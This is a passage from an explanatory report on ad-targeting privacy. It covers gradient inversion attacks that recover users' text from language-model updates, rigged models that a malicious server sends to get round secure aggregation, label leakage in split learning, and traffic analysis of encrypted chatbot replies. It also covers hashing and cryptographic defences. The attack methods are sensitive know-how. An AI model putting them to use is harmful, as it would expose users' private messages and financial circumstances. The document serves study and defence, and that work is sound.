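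The zero seems to follow from an assumption that data can't leak unless someone uploads it. Feng and colleagues describe local training as "completely eliminating the risk of privacy leakage", and they justify its top score partly by how much users trust it, though trust doesn't measure how well a system protects them.

The experiment also doesn't show how much local training reduces accuracy. The researchers don't say whether BERT's 15.5% click-through rate came from the local or the cloud version. Their data came from public datasets and simulation, although the abstract refers to real user data.

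The paper also describes the system as creating labels for each user from "the parameters uploaded by the local model", which undercuts the claim that nothing leaves the phone. If the phone uploads parameters, the server receives something the phone computed from the person's data. If the server turns those parameters into labels, it has a profile of that person.

### What stays on the phone and what leaves it

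Local training can mean that a phone adjusts its own copy of a model and never sends that copy anywhere, so the platform receives nothing from the training. Someone who gets into the phone could still attack the model, and the platform would still receive ad requests and clicks, as it does with on-device selection.

But one phone has little data to learn from. At the 2.9% click rate in the invented auction, 100 loan ads would produce about three clicks. The phone would have to start with a model that the company had trained on other people's data, which the company would still need to collect.

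Federated learning avoids this by combining what many phones learn. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey*, a review of privacy in mobile LLMs, give the usual assurance, which is that each phone shares "only these updates, not the sensitive data". Brendan McMahan and colleagues published the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017:

1. The server sends the current model to a group of phones.
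2. Each phone trains the model on its own records, often for several passes.
3. Each phone sends back its update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The server averages the updates, usually counting phones with more records more heavily, and adds the result to the model.
5. The server sends the new model to another group of phones and repeats the process.

For phone k with nₖ records, out of n records in total, the fourth step is:

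new weight = old weight + Σ (nₖ / n) × Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change that phone k reports. If the tenant's phone has 10 records and reports a change of +0.30, and another phone has 30 records and reports −0.10, the average is (10 × 0.30 − 30 × 0.10) / 40 = 0. This weight stays the same in the shared model, so comparing the old and new models doesn't reveal either phone's change. But the server received +0.30 from the tenant's phone, unless a protocol such as secure aggregation hid the individual updates.

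In a simpler version called FedSGD, each phone takes one training step and sends the gradient itself. Most of the attacks below assume this version because one gradient is easier to analyse than the result of many steps.

### Recovering the data by division

In some models, a server can recover a person's data from a gradient with one division. The simplest click model has a single linear layer. With three inputs, it computes:

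z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

ŷ = σ(z)

The constant b is also called the bias, and ŷ is the predicted chance of a click. Let y be 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not. Under the usual training rule for clicks, the model's error is e = ŷ − y. Changing w₁ slightly changes z by x₁ times as much, while changing b changes z by the same amount. The gradients are therefore:

gradient for wᵢ = e × xᵢ

gradient for b = e

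Dividing each weight's gradient by the bias gradient cancels the error and leaves the input.

Suppose the tenant's phone records three numbers: 3 weeks behind on rent, 2 loan ads opened this month and 20 hours of work a week. The model predicts a 2.9% chance that the tenant will click on the loan ad. The tenant clicks, so the prediction error is e = 0.029 − 1 = −0.971.

| | Weeks behind | Loan ads opened | Weekly hours | Bias |
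|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data on the phone | 3 | 2 | 20 | |
| Gradient that the phone sends | −2.913 | −1.942 | −19.42 | −0.971 |
| Gradient divided by −0.971 | 3 | 2 | 20 | |

The server recovers all three numbers exactly. It also learns that the tenant clicked, because the error is negative only when y is 1.

A phone usually averages the gradient over several records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division then returns an average of the inputs, weighted by each record's share of the total error. Suppose the phone also has a record from before the tenant's hours fell, with the values (0, 0, 40), and that the tenant ignored the loan ad that time. If the model again predicted 2.9%, the error for that record is 0.029. The division returns (3.1, 2.1, 19.4), which is very close to the record with the click, because the click was unexpected and its error is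 more than 30 times as large.

If the tenant had clicked both times, the division would return (1.5, 1, 30), which matches neither record. But both records belong to the tenant, so this average still describes one person. Averaging gives better protection when a hospital or shop trains on many people's records at once.

Click models also tend to have a table of embeddings with one row for each ad or product. In plain gradient training, a row changes only if the phone used it. The changed rows therefore identify ads and products in that person's history, without any need to invert the gradients.

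### When the server rigs the model

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the updates. A malicious server also changes the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Diana and colleagues use a malicious server to separate records that a phone has mixed together.

The attack targets layers whose units output zero when their total is negative, so a record that gives a unit a negative total adds nothing to that unit's gradient. The server gives several units the same weights but different constants, so that each unit responds to a slightly different set of records. One unit might respond to anyone who works more than 15 hours a week and the next to anyone who works more than 30. The difference between their gradients then comes only from people who work between 15 and 30 hours.

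The server uses an algebraic test to check whether that gap contains exactly one record. If it does, the division returns the record. If it contains several, the server sends more closely spaced thresholds in the next round.

The test matters because attackers can't easily check tabular data by eye. A badly reconstructed photograph looks wrong, but an invented row of ages and incomes can look real. Diana and colleagues recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data, along with the values the model was learning to predict. Their attack assumes that each client takes one training step on all its data and doesn't check the model it receives, and that the attacker knows the range of each input.

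### From gradients to sentences

A language model turns each token into an embedding with hundreds or thousands of entries, and its first attention layer multiplies those embeddings by tables of weights. The gradient of one such table, G, still consists of inputs times errors, now added up over all the tokens:

G = ZᵀE

Z has a row for each token's embedding, E has a row for each token's error, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Every column of G mixes the token embeddings, so a simple division no longer separates them. But tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test each token in it.

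*DAGER* (2024) introduced this test. In a simplified example, embeddings have three entries and a message has two tokens, "rent" at (1, 0, 1) and "late" at (0, 1, 1). Any mixture of the two has the form (p, q, p + q), so its third entry is the sum of the first two. The attacker sees this pattern in the columns of G and checks each token in the vocabulary against it. "Rent" and "late" fit, but "holiday", at (1, 1, 0), does not.

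If an embedding had only three entries, a wrong word could easily fit by chance. With thousands of entries, this almost never happens as long as the update covers fewer tokens than the embedding has entries. The limit is 768 tokens for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA2-7B.

The attacker then has to put the tokens in order. Models such as GPT-2 process text from left to right, so the attacker can build a sentence one token at a time, using the second layer's gradient to reject wrong continuations. BERT processes text in both directions, so the attacker must test whole sentences, and the number of possible sentences grows very quickly with length.

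The test results reflect this difference. They are given as ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many tokens the original and the reconstruction share, with 100 meaning a perfect match. On LLaMA2-7B, DAGER scored between 98 and 100 from updates covering 128 short texts. On BERT, it scored 100 when an update covered one text, but between 37 and 74 when it covered eight.

Feng and colleagues used BERT to read the text of ads, so an attack of this kind would reveal which ads the phone had trained on. If the model were trained on chats, the attack would reveal the chats.

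Several passes of local training gave surprisingly little protection. With GPT-2 and 16 short film reviews, DAGER still scored 95 after ten passes and 96 after twenty. Its score fell to 84 when each training step was five times larger than usual.

### The strongest recent attacks

DAGER struggles when an update covers many long texts. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses this by choosing between whole sentences instead of tokens in its final step. The attack collects likely tokens, uses them to write many candidate sentences, and calculates the gradient each would produce. It then looks for the small set of candidates whose gradients add up to the one the server received.

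Li and Li tested their attack on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At 16 reviews, an update could cover 8,192 tokens, twice the number of entries in a GPT-J embedding. Their attack scored 76, against 32 for DAGER, and it recovered some meaningful text even from 128 reviews. Li and Li label some of their scores ROUGE-L, which rewards tokens in the right order, but list the same scores in their appendix as ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words. The advantage over DAGER is large whichever measure they used.

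Another weakness of DAGER is that it accepts or rejects each token with a strict threshold, so small rounding errors can make it reject the right ones. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting with a random embedding, adjusting it to fit the pattern in the gradients of 15 layers as closely as possible, and then picking the nearest token. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it scored 99 for one 16-token passage and 92 for eight such passages.

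When the researchers stored the gradients with 16 bits per number instead of 32, TIGER's score for four passages fell only from 99 to 95, while DAGER's fell to zero. But *DAGER* reports scores above 99 for two Llama 3 models with 16-bit numbers. The difference may come from the models, the number format or the settings. A failed attack is weak evidence that the data is safe, because another team may succeed with different settings.

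Both attacks assume an honest-but-curious server that receives gradients for the whole model. That is difficult on a phone, because an update to all 4 billion parameters would take about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number, too much to upload regularly. A company would more likely use LoRA, which trains only two thin tables of weights.

LoRA also makes it harder for an honest server to recover the text. A LoRA table four numbers wide gives the server a gradient with only four columns, and DAGER needs at least as many columns as the update has tokens. DAGER scored 94 to 95 with tables 256 wide, but Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that the usual width is between 1 and 64. In their tests on 16-token texts, DAGER's performance dropped sharply once the tables were less than 16 wide. LoRA also normally freezes the table of word embeddings, so the server can no longer identify the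 words by seeing which rows changed.

Sami and colleagues get around the narrow tables with a malicious server:

1. The server sends out a rigged model whose early layers pass each token's embedding along almost unchanged, and which adds a large numerical marker for each position in the text.
2. It sets the thin tables so that each column of the gradient responds to the marker of one position.
3. The phone trains as usual and sends its gradient, in which each column is now close to a multiple of one token's embedding.
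4. The server divides out the multiple, subtracts the marker and looks up the token.

Tables four numbers wide reveal four tokens per layer, so four layers are enough for a 16-token text, which is about the length of the tenant's question about rent and eviction. For single texts, the attack was perfect or nearly perfect on three of the four models tested and somewhat less accurate on the fourth, BERT-large. The recovered texts included a question about heavy water in nuclear explosions and a review recommending a barbecue restaurant.

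| Attack | Server | Model and text | Texts in the update | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Honest but curious | LLaMA2-7B, short texts | 128 | 98–100 |
| Li and Li | Honest but curious | GPT-J, reviews of up to 512 tokens | 16 | 76 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Honest but curious | Gemma 3 4B, 16-token passages | 8 | 92 |
| Sami and colleagues | Malicious | RoBERTa with LoRA, 16-token texts | 8 | 98–100 |
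| Sami and colleagues | Malicious | RoBERTa with LoRA, 16-token texts | 64 | 42–52 |

RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT. The scores aren't strictly comparable, since Sami and colleagues report the share of tokens recovered and the other teams use versions of ROUGE. None of these teams showed an honest server reading a 16-token message from LoRA tables only four numbers wide, so for that design the evidence of leakage comes only from attacks in which the server cheats.

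### How realistic are these attacks?

The evidence on images is much less alarming. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that start with a random image and adjust it until its gradient matches the real one. They conclude that recovering images "appears improbable" with an honest-but-curious server and modern, well-tuned models, even when an update is based on a single image. Three object-detection systems all resisted the attacks under normal training. One became vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in the mode meant for making predictions.

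Most of the team works at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that sells federated learning software. Their conclusion agrees with that of *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), an experimental comparison of different types of attack. But Valadi and colleagues leave open whether this conclusion applies to other kinds of data, and there is good reason to think text is different, because an attacker can check every token in a vocabulary but has no such list for the pixels of a photograph. An attack on the click model with three inputs requires no search.

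Several conditions on a phone favour the attacker. The server supplies the model, so it has every weight. A phone collects few new records each day, and updates computed from few records are the easiest to invert. Kalikman and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how many texts the update covers and how long each one is. A platform that designs the training software could arrange this.

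Other conditions can make these attacks harder. Secure aggregation can hide each phone's update from the server, and Kalikman and colleagues didn't test their attack against it. Adding noise to updates can also weaken the attacks. A phone that trains on a very long chat history in one step might exceed the token limit, although Li and Li show that some attacks still work beyond it.

The threat from a malicious server depends on whether anyone would notice the attack. Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that clients can detect a rigged model by inspecting it or its gradients. Sami and colleagues argue, in effect, that people don't check, because phones usually train in the background while they charge. The attack needs only one round, so the server would already have the text by the time anyone noticed worse predictions. The rigged model is useless for choosing ads, but a platform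 could send it to the tenant's phone alone.

In advertising, the platform may also write the app that does the checking. An independent check would have to come from the maker of the phone's operating system or an outside auditor, who could confirm that every phone receives the same model. A dishonest platform could simply change its app to upload the chats. Gradient inversion matters more when the platform keeps its promise not to collect the chats but stores the updates, which an employee, a thief or a court could later obtain.

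Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot project in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, concluded that the model weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that the other could extract. The providers didn't extend the project. IMY has since become more favourable to federated learning, as long as organisations assess the risks of each project.

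When only two participants average their updates, each can work out the other's. If two hospitals' updates count equally, a shared weight rises by 0.05 and one hospital's update was −0.10, then the other's must have been 2 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20. In an ad system that averaged updates from thousands of phones, one phone could not work out another's update this way.

### When the platform and the advertiser train together

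Advertisers and platforms can also train a model together without giving each other their records. With a loan ad, for example, the platform knows who clicked and what it has inferred about them, while the lender knows who then applied. *ExPLoit* (2021) describes this division of data in conversion prediction, which estimates whether a click will lead to a purchase.

If the lender sends its conversions through a pixel, the platform already knows who applied. Some advertisers may not want to share this, and for them the privacy question is whether the platform can work it out anyway. The method they might use is called split learning, because each company holds part of the model. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) describes the process:

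1. The companies find the people who appear in both sets of records, using a protocol called private set intersection, which is designed to reveal only the matches.
2. The platform runs its part of the model on each person's data and sends the lender the result, a list of numbers h.
3. The lender runs the rest of the model, predicts whether the person will apply, and compares the prediction with what happened.
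4. The lender sends back the gradient for h, which tells the platform how to adjust its part.

The gradient reveals the outcome, even though the lender never sends it. If the lender's part of the model is a single linear layer with weights v, the gradient for h is e × v, where e is again the prediction minus the outcome. The weights v are the same for everyone in the batch, so the gradients differ in length only because the errors differ.

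Suppose 5% of people who click on the loan ad go on to apply, and the model predicts 5% for everybody.

| | Error | Length of gradient, if v has length 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant, who applied | 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 | 1.9 |
| Visitor who didn't apply | 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 | 0.1 |

The tenant's gradient is 19 times as long. The platform can sort the gradients by length and read off the list of applicants.

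The gap narrows as the model learns to predict a higher chance for people who do apply. But purchases are hard to predict. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) notes that the model remains less confident about buyers than non-buyers, so its errors on buyers stay larger. In that paper's tests, the length of the gradient separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.9 throughout training, where random guessing would give 0.5.

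Making every gradient the same length wouldn't hide who applied. The error is negative for people who applied and positive for everyone else, so their gradients point in opposite directions. The platform would see two groups and could assume that the smaller one contains the applicants, since conversion rates rarely exceed 30%. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* also tests an attack that uses direction, comparing each person's gradient with that of one known buyer.

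*Training on Fake Labels* also describes an attack by Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi in which the platform trains its own system to recover the outcomes, using known properties of the dataset in place of the true answers. The platform can follow the protocol exactly in all these attacks, because the gradients that reveal the outcomes are part of normal training.

The lender also gets information about each visitor, in the form of h, an embedding of what the platform knows about that person. In the early rounds h may be close to noise, but training adjusts the platform's part of the model to make h useful for predicting who will apply for a loan. By the end of training, the lender could judge how closely a new visitor resembles its past borrowers by comparing their embeddings, without seeing any chats.

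## What does encrypting data in transit or hashing identifiers hide?

Encryption lets data leave a device while hiding it from anyone without the key, so how well it protects the tenant depends on who has the key.

| Encryption | Who has the key | Who can't read the chat | Who still can |
|---|---|---|---|
| In transit | The tenant's browser and the chatbot company's server | Internet provider, café Wi-Fi | The company |
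| At rest (in storage) | Usually the company or its cloud supplier | Someone who steals a disk | The company's software, and staff with access |
| End to end | The devices of the people in the conversation | The company that carries the messages | The people in the conversation |

Chatbots mostly use the first two. When the tenant opens a chatbot's website, the browser and the server connect using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a secret key that they use to scramble what they send. The company's server then decrypts the question about rent because the model needs to read it, and the ad system can read it too.

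TLS encrypts a chatbot user's question on its way to the company, which can read it on arrival. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about an attack on chatbot traffic, calls this traffic "end-to-end encrypted", which is true only if the company counts as one of the ends. End-to-end encryption protects people from the company that carries their messages, but a chatbot company is the recipient. Hiding the question from the company would require running the model on the user's phone or inside protected hardware.

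TLS doesn't stop the trackers described earlier either, because they read the page after the browser has decrypted it. Bekos and colleagues counted an average of 118 requests to trackers per prompt on the 25 general chatbots they tested. Among the chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, the trackers could always read the text in these requests.

### What WhatsApp can use for ads

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts personal messages end to end and shows ads in Status, where people post temporary updates, and in Channels, which are one-way broadcasts. Meta's *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025) lists the data it uses to choose the ads: a person's country or city, their language, the Channels they follow and how they interact with ads. Techweez's *WhatsApp quietly rolls out ads in Status and Channels* (2025) adds age, where applicable, and the content people engage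 with in Channels.

Meta can't read a WhatsApp message in which the tenant tells a friend that the rent is late. But if the tenant follows a Channel about getting out of debt and taps on an ad for a loan, Meta can use both facts to choose the next ad.

Meta also says that people's groups "will not be used" for ads, whereas WhatsApp's *Ads built with privacy in mind* tells advertisers that messages "can't be used to show people ads". Encryption doesn't enforce the promise about groups, because WhatsApp has to know who is in a group to deliver its messages. Researchers can examine the app to check how it encrypts messages, but they would need access to Meta's servers to check what Meta does with group lists.

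People can also link WhatsApp to their Facebook and Instagram accounts through Meta's Accounts Center. WhatsApp ads can then use their ad preferences and information from their other Meta accounts. WhatsApp also shares information in the other direction, including age, device details, app usage and activity in Channels, according to Meta's *Adding your WhatsApp account to an Accounts Center*. Under a legal notice from WhatsApp (2025), Meta may use shared information to show ads on Facebook and Instagram.

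WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out promoted channels and status ads globally* reports that an ad-free subscription also requires adding WhatsApp to an Accounts Center. The subscription is open only to adults and typically costs €3 a month on the web or €4 through an app store.

### What an eavesdropper learns from encrypted chats

Someone watching the network can usually see which service a person connects to, even if they can't read the messages. If the tenant uses a chatbot that only gives debt advice, the connection alone suggests that they are looking for help with debt. With a general chatbot, the observer can look for clues about the conversation in the size and timing of the encrypted data, a technique called traffic analysis.

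Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. TLS hides the text of each piece but hardly changes its length:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + constant

Suppose the server sends one token at a time, and each encrypted message is 100 bytes longer than the text it carries. A message containing "late" is then 104 bytes long, and one containing "eviction" is 108. Many words have the same length, but far fewer sentences match a long sequence of lengths. In 2024 Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky used an LLM to guess text from such sequences. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

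In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft paper behind the blog post, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out one topic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each model, they trained classifiers to separate the two groups using only the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses, then tested them on 20 held-out versions of the question.

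A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others, and about 50% if it guesses. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and 71% on the most resistant, Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough.

Real traffic would contain far fewer conversations about any one topic, so the researchers estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify 20% of these conversations with no false alarms (100% precision).

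The test was too small to establish this. For several models, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the target conversations. One false alarm would produce exactly this drop if the test included about 2,340 unrelated questions, or a fifth of those collected. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 2,340 questions could still have an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 780, and would then flag about 13 of the 10,000 conversations wrongly and at most one correctly. Microsoft acknowledges that its figures are projections limited by the amount of data. But an observer could reduce false alarms by watching the same person for weeks, since someone worried about debt is likely to ask about it more than once.

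### How companies responded

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, one of the models that benefited least from them:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the amount of data sent.

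The researchers began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while some other companies declined or didn't reply. Microsoft judged that random padding had reduced the danger on its own service until it was "no longer a practical risk". A score of 92.9% is still far above guessing, although when a topic is rare, even a modest loss of accuracy can cause false alarms to far outnumber the real targets.

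Fixing a model provider's own chatbot doesn't protect every chatbot that uses the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that the chatbots run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google padded and grouped their data, so an observer saw only large blocks. When another company builds a chatbot on one of these models, its server decrypts the answer and sends it on to the user, often one token at a time, which exposes the token lengths again.

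The researchers tested this by building a chatbot on GPT-4o with a common web framework. From its encrypted traffic, they identified which of ten medical topics a conversation was about 92% of the time, and which of ten legal topics 89% of the time. For DeepSeek's own chatbot, the figures were 98% and 93%. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. These tests favoured the attacker because the attacker had thousands of example conversations from the same chatbot, and because the medical questions all asked the model to choose from a list of diseases.

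*NetEcho* also presents a system that recovers whole conversations, with an average success rate of 95%. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the recovered text is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. Such a text could reveal that the tenant asked about eviction but get the details of the case wrong.

More recent work suggests that the encrypted response also reveals what kind of task the person set. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted chats with ten open models on their own server. Using only the responses, their classifiers identified which of six categories a prompt belonged to 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The categories were tasks such as coding, summarising and mathematical reasoning, so the result is little evidence that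 subjects such as debt can be identified. Each category also had only ten different prompts.

All these teams analysed traffic they had generated themselves, and none checked whether internet providers use the method to target ads. People worried about this can use a chatbot that sends its answer all at once, or a VPN, which passes their traffic through another company's server. The VPN company can then see the traffic instead.

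### Why hashing an email address doesn't make it anonymous

Advertisers often hash the email addresses and phone numbers in a customer list before uploading it. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length that looks random. Unlike encryption, it uses no key, so anyone can run the same function, and the same input always gives the same output.

Matching depends on the same email address always producing the same hash. The lender hashes the tenant's address and uploads the result. The platform hashes its own users' addresses and looks for a match. If it finds one, it learns that the tenant is on the lender's list, just as it would if the lender had uploaded the address itself. When Cox tested ChatGPT's ad system, he found that OpenAI accepts both hashed and unhashed addresses.

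The same applies to trackers. Bekos and colleagues found that the education and legal chatbots that leaked email addresses mostly sent them as hashes. Google can hash the address of every Gmail account, so it can identify the person from a hashed Gmail address.

Phone numbers are even easier to recover, because someone can hash all of them. A US number has ten digits, and neither the area code nor the next three digits can begin with 0 or 1. That leaves at most:

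8 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 10 × 10 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion numbers

A laptop that computes 10 million hashes a second would need about 11 minutes to hash all 6.4 billion possible values. A graphics card that computes a billion a second, which is slow for a modern one, would need 6.4 seconds. The hashes could also be saved and reused. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 205 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

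Email addresses are harder to guess because no complete list of them exists, so unusual ones might stay hidden if a thief stole a file of hashed addresses. Adding a secret value to each address before hashing would make guessing harder for the thief, but the platform would need the same secret to find matches, so it could still test any address.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has warned companies for more than a decade that hashing personal data doesn't make it anonymous. Its staff wrote in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) that companies shouldn't describe hashed data as anonymous, and that a computer can now reverse a hashed Social Security number, which has nine digits, in seconds.

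The FTC post describes a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would work out whose addresses they were, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target ads. In 2023 the FTC approved an order banning BetterHelp from sharing sensitive health data for advertising.

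### What private set intersection would add

Private set intersection, which reveals only the matches between two companies' records, could replace the plain exchange of hashes. In one common version, each company scrambles the hashes with its own secret number. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so entries for the same person still match.

In a toy example, the lender's secret number is 3 and the platform's is 7. Each company raises a hash to the power of its secret number, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Then the other company does the same to the result.

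| Person | Whose list | Hash | After one company | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Lender's | 5 | 24 | 16 |
| Tenant | Platform's | 5 | 52 | 16 |
| Another applicant | Lender's | 11 | 18 | 48 |
| Another user | Platform's | 20 | 33 | 82 |

Both of the tenant's entries become 16, because (5³)⁷ and (5⁷)³ both equal 5²¹. Nobody else's entries match. Real systems use numbers so large that working backwards from 24 to 5 is impractical.

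The platform needs to know which of its users matched so that it can show them the ad. It sends its scrambled entries to the lender, which scrambles them again and returns them in the same order. The platform also scrambles the lender's entries again and compares the two lists. It learns that the tenant applied to the lender, but it learns nothing about the other applicant except that the lender's list has one more entry.

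| Method | What the platform learns about applicants who use it | What it learns about other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Who they are | Their email addresses or phone numbers |
| Hashed list | Who they are | Phone numbers, by guessing, and any email address it can guess |
| Private set intersection | Who they are | How many there are |

The three methods have the same result for the tenant, who uses the platform. Private set intersection protects the lender's other customers, and the lender doesn't find out which of its applicants have accounts.

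The protocol doesn't check that the entries on either list are genuine. A dishonest platform could add the phone numbers of people who don't use its service and learn which of them had applied for a loan. But it could no longer test billions of numbers in private, because the lender would have to scramble each one and could refuse a suspiciously long list.

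## Can a company choose ads using data it cannot read?

Private set intersection can only find which people appear on both of two hidden lists. Choosing an ad and training the model that predicts clicks take longer calculations. Four techniques let a company run them on data it can't read. Secure aggregation adds up numbers from many devices. Homomorphic encryption computes on data while it stays encrypted. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates it inside a protected part of one computer.

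### Secure aggregation

Gradient inversion can reveal the data behind a single phone's update, but the server in federated learning needs only the total of all the phones' updates. In 2017 Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the standard protocol for giving the server only that total. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

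Suppose three phones each report a change to the same weight, in hundredths. The arithmetic wraps round at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. The tenant's phone shares the mask 47 with phone B and the mask 82 with phone C, and B and C share the mask 15.

| Phone | True update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | +30 | +47, +82 | 159, which wraps to 59 |
| B | −10 | −47, +15 | −42, which wraps to 58 |
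| C | +5 | −82, −15 | −92, which wraps to 8 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 125, which wraps to 25 |

The server learns nothing about the tenant from the 59, because any other update could also have become 59 with different masks. The phones agree on masks by sending messages through the server, which can't work out the masks from those messages. This step uses the same kind of arithmetic as private set intersection. If a phone loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, so the protocol lets the remaining phones help the server remove them.

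The cost is small. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 phones, an update of about 2 megabytes grows to about 3.6.

Secure aggregation hides each phone's value from a server that follows the protocol and from anyone who later steals what the server stored. But the total can still reveal a person's value. If the platform controls phones B and C, it can subtract their values, −10 and +5, from the total of 25 to get the tenant's +30. A platform that can register fake phones could do this to anyone.

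Even when a sum covers thousands of real phones, part of it can come from just one. A phone normally changes only the embedding rows of ads it has seen, so if the tenant is the only participant who saw a small lender's ad, the total for that ad's row is the tenant's own update.

A malicious server can create such a case itself. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, describes a server that sends different models to different phones in the same round. If it sends B and C a model rigged so that their updates come out as zero, the total is the tenant's update. The paper concludes that secure aggregation, as companies have combined it with federated learning, adds no security against a malicious server. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the attack works no matter how many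 phones take part.

The survey recommends checking that every phone received the same model. That would stop this attack, as long as someone other than the platform does the checking. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) proposes adding noise to the updates as a further defence against a malicious server.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the tenant's phone encrypts the question about rent, the server runs its model on the encrypted version, and the phone decrypts the answer. The key never leaves the phone, so the server can read neither the question nor the answer.

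This is slow mainly because the encryption depends on noise. Roughly, the phone stores the number 3 as 3,000, adds a little random noise, say 4, and hides the result with its key. If the server multiplies this by 7, the phone later decrypts 21,028 and rounds it correctly to 21. If the server then multiplies by 30, the phone decrypts 630,840 and rounds it to 631 instead of 630. To prevent such errors, the server must regularly reset the noise without decrypting anything. This step, called bootstrapping, takes a lot of computation, and a language model needs it thousands of times. Encrypted data also takes up far more memory. *AEGIS* (2026) explains that longer texts quickly make the encrypted data and the model's weights too large for one graphics card.

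In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) timed encrypted decoding with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each new token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715 before their optimisations. Copilot's ad system begins by writing short search phrases. At this speed, processing the prompt and writing ten tokens of search phrases would take about 2.8 hours, and GPT-2 small is far too weak to write good ones.

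Work on genomic models, which read DNA much as language models read text, gives similar results. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports 1.86 hours for a single input of 103 tokens. *CipherGenome* (2026) is much faster because the user's device does the steps that are hardest to do on encrypted data. It takes 5.03 seconds for 1,024 tokens, compared with 1.33 seconds without encryption. But the device and the server exchange data twice in every layer of the model. One version sent 8.94 megabytes per token, or about 9 gigabytes for the whole input. Sending that much data is practical between machines in a data centre, but not between a server and a phone that is loading an ad.

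Sharing the work this way also exposes the company's model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, whose system similarly relies on help from the user's device, warns that a determined user could recover the weights one segment at a time by ordinary regression. An ad platform would probably worry about a rival posing as a customer to do this.

*Cachemir* (2026) applies homomorphic encryption to models as large as Meta's Llama-3-8B, but it estimates the total running time from timings of the parts of the computation.

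### Multi-party computation

Multi-party computation (MPC) relies on several computers whose operators don't combine their data. The tenant's phone splits each number into random pieces, called shares, and sends one to each computer.

Suppose the number is 15, the first entry of the tenant's embedding multiplied by ten. The phone picks 62 at random for one server and sends 53 to the other, since 62 + 53 = 115, which wraps to 15. Either share alone is just a random number. If the model has to multiply the entry by 3, each server multiplies its own share:

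62 × 3 = 186, which wraps to 86

53 × 3 = 159, which wraps to 59

86 + 59 = 145, which wraps to 45, or 15 × 3

Additions and multiplications by known weights are therefore efficient. A sigmoid, or a comparison to find the highest bid, can't be split up this way. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that these steps need heavier cryptography, and every layer of a language model includes steps like these.

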